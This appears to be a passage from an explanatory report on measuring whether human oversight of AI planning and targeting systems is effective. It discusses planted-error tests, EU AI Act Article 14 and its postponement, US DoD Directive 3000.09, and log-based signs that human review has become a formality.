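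Planting errors in live work would test officers under real conditions while letting the testers know which plans are wrong. A station that handles 96 plans an hour around the clock and plants an error in one of every 100 would plant 277 errors in 12 days. A quieter station could compare its screens in a short exercise with many errors, then plant a few in live work to check that officers stay alert.

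### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, including human oversight. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, with suitable interface tools. An assessor could test most of the abilities that the article requires overseers to have:

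| Overseers must be able to | Possible test |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and detect anomalies | Correct rejection rate on planted errors |
| Stay aware of automation bias | A questionnaire can test awareness, but not behaviour |
| Interpret the output correctly | Questions about what a plan would do |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Reject a plan on the live system and see what happens |
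| Stop the system safely | Press the stop button while it is working |

The article doesn't set a minimum correct rejection rate or state how much time an overseer must have. Its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider and an inspector could agree on every test result but disagree about whether oversight was effective.

Awareness of automation bias is the hardest requirement to enforce. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, examines this difficulty and argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a supplier's manual might warn officers about overreliance, but the warning would not reduce their workload if the station sends them 150 plans an hour.

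Oversight is meant to reduce the risks that remain after a system meets the Act's other requirements. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists risk management, accuracy and cybersecurity among those requirements. This is a reason to test the interface with planted errors that those safeguards would miss.

For some systems that identify people remotely from features such as their faces, the law requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Some police, migration and border uses are exempt. If each reviewer independently catches 73% of wrong matches, together they catch 93%. If the same misleading image causes both to make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 73%. A test should therefore measure how often both reviewers miss the same planted error.

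None of this applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk requirements. The new start dates are 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I. Systems already in use before these dates are covered only if their design later changes significantly. However, systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change, and this would include the coastguard's planner if it counts as high-risk. According to the regulation, the technical standards that would help providers comply have been delayed. The Commission is also to issue guidelines on Article 14, which could still specify a test.

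The same regulation handles aviation separately, by amending the EU's civil aviation law so that future detailed rules on AI safety components must take the high-risk requirements "into account", including the one on oversight. This leaves aviation regulators to decide what an explanation for a pilot or controller must contain and how to test it. Existing alerting rules are specific enough for an inspector to check, for example, whether a cockpit warning reaches the crew through two senses. Inspectors would need an agreed measure before they could check in the same way whether an AI system is "effectively overseen".

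### What the US Defense Department requires

*DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing, along with training and procedures for each system. A department summary adds that a weapon must have shown suitable performance and reliability under realistic conditions.

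These requirements would support the kind of test described here, with trained crews, planted errors and a real deadline. But testers can't tell whether the level of judgement is "appropriate" until someone defines that term, for example as rejecting at least 80% of wrong targets within 60 seconds. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the directive for repeating this wording from its 2012 version without clarifying it. The directive also excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so it may not cover software such as Maven, which proposes targets but doesn't fire at them.

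The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" may become law without becoming more precise. The Senate Armed Services Committee included it in the draft defence bill for 2027 that it finished in June 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The draft would also require systems to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility". That requirement identifies who answers for a strike, but an officer can be responsible for a decision they had no time to check.

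The department also has guidelines on responsible AI, and its 2021 memo setting them out encourages real-time monitoring. In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on three of the ten projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, and officials on four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the guidelines. Some projects were at an early stage, and the survey covered only ten of more than 300. But the office that manages education on the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest.

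### Signs that review has become nominal

Officers who pass a test before launch may stop reading the plans a year later. Someone can detect this by comparing the control room's log with what is known about the plans.

An approval rate near 100% is suspicious only if the share of plans that are wrong is larger than the share that officers reject. The log gives an upper limit on how many bad plans officers can be catching:

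- Correct rejection rate ≤ share of plans rejected ÷ share of plans that are wrong

If officers reject 0.5% of plans and later checks show that 5% were wrong, the officers caught at most one bad plan in ten. If only 0.5% were wrong, the same rejection rate could come from perfect review.

Decision times can show that an officer didn't read the whole screen. If a summary takes 25 seconds to read, an officer who approves it after six has read about a quarter of it. This may be enough if the important facts come first and the officer knows the layout. The station should measure how long attentive officers take to read the rows they need, then count how many live approvals are faster. A long decision time is weaker evidence that the officer read the summary, because the officer may have been on the phone while it was on the screen.

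Another warning sign is that officers respond the same way regardless of what is in the summary. If they approve plans marked "Not known" as quickly and as often as complete ones, they are probably not reading that line. It is also a warning sign if nobody opens the evidence before approving an irreversible action.

Planted errors give the clearest evidence, although a single miss means little. An officer who normally catches 73% of bad plans will miss one planted error 27% of the time, but three in a row only about 2% of the time. Among many officers, a few will miss three in a row by chance, so a manager should repeat the check before drawing conclusions about anyone.

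If officers keep missing planted errors, the station can repeat the exercise with half as many plans an hour. If they then catch the errors, the workload was probably too high. If not, the station should look at the screen, the training and whether officers had the information to recognise the errors. Officers who catch errors in an announced exercise but miss similar ones on an equally busy live shift have the skill and the time, but have probably stopped looking for errors.
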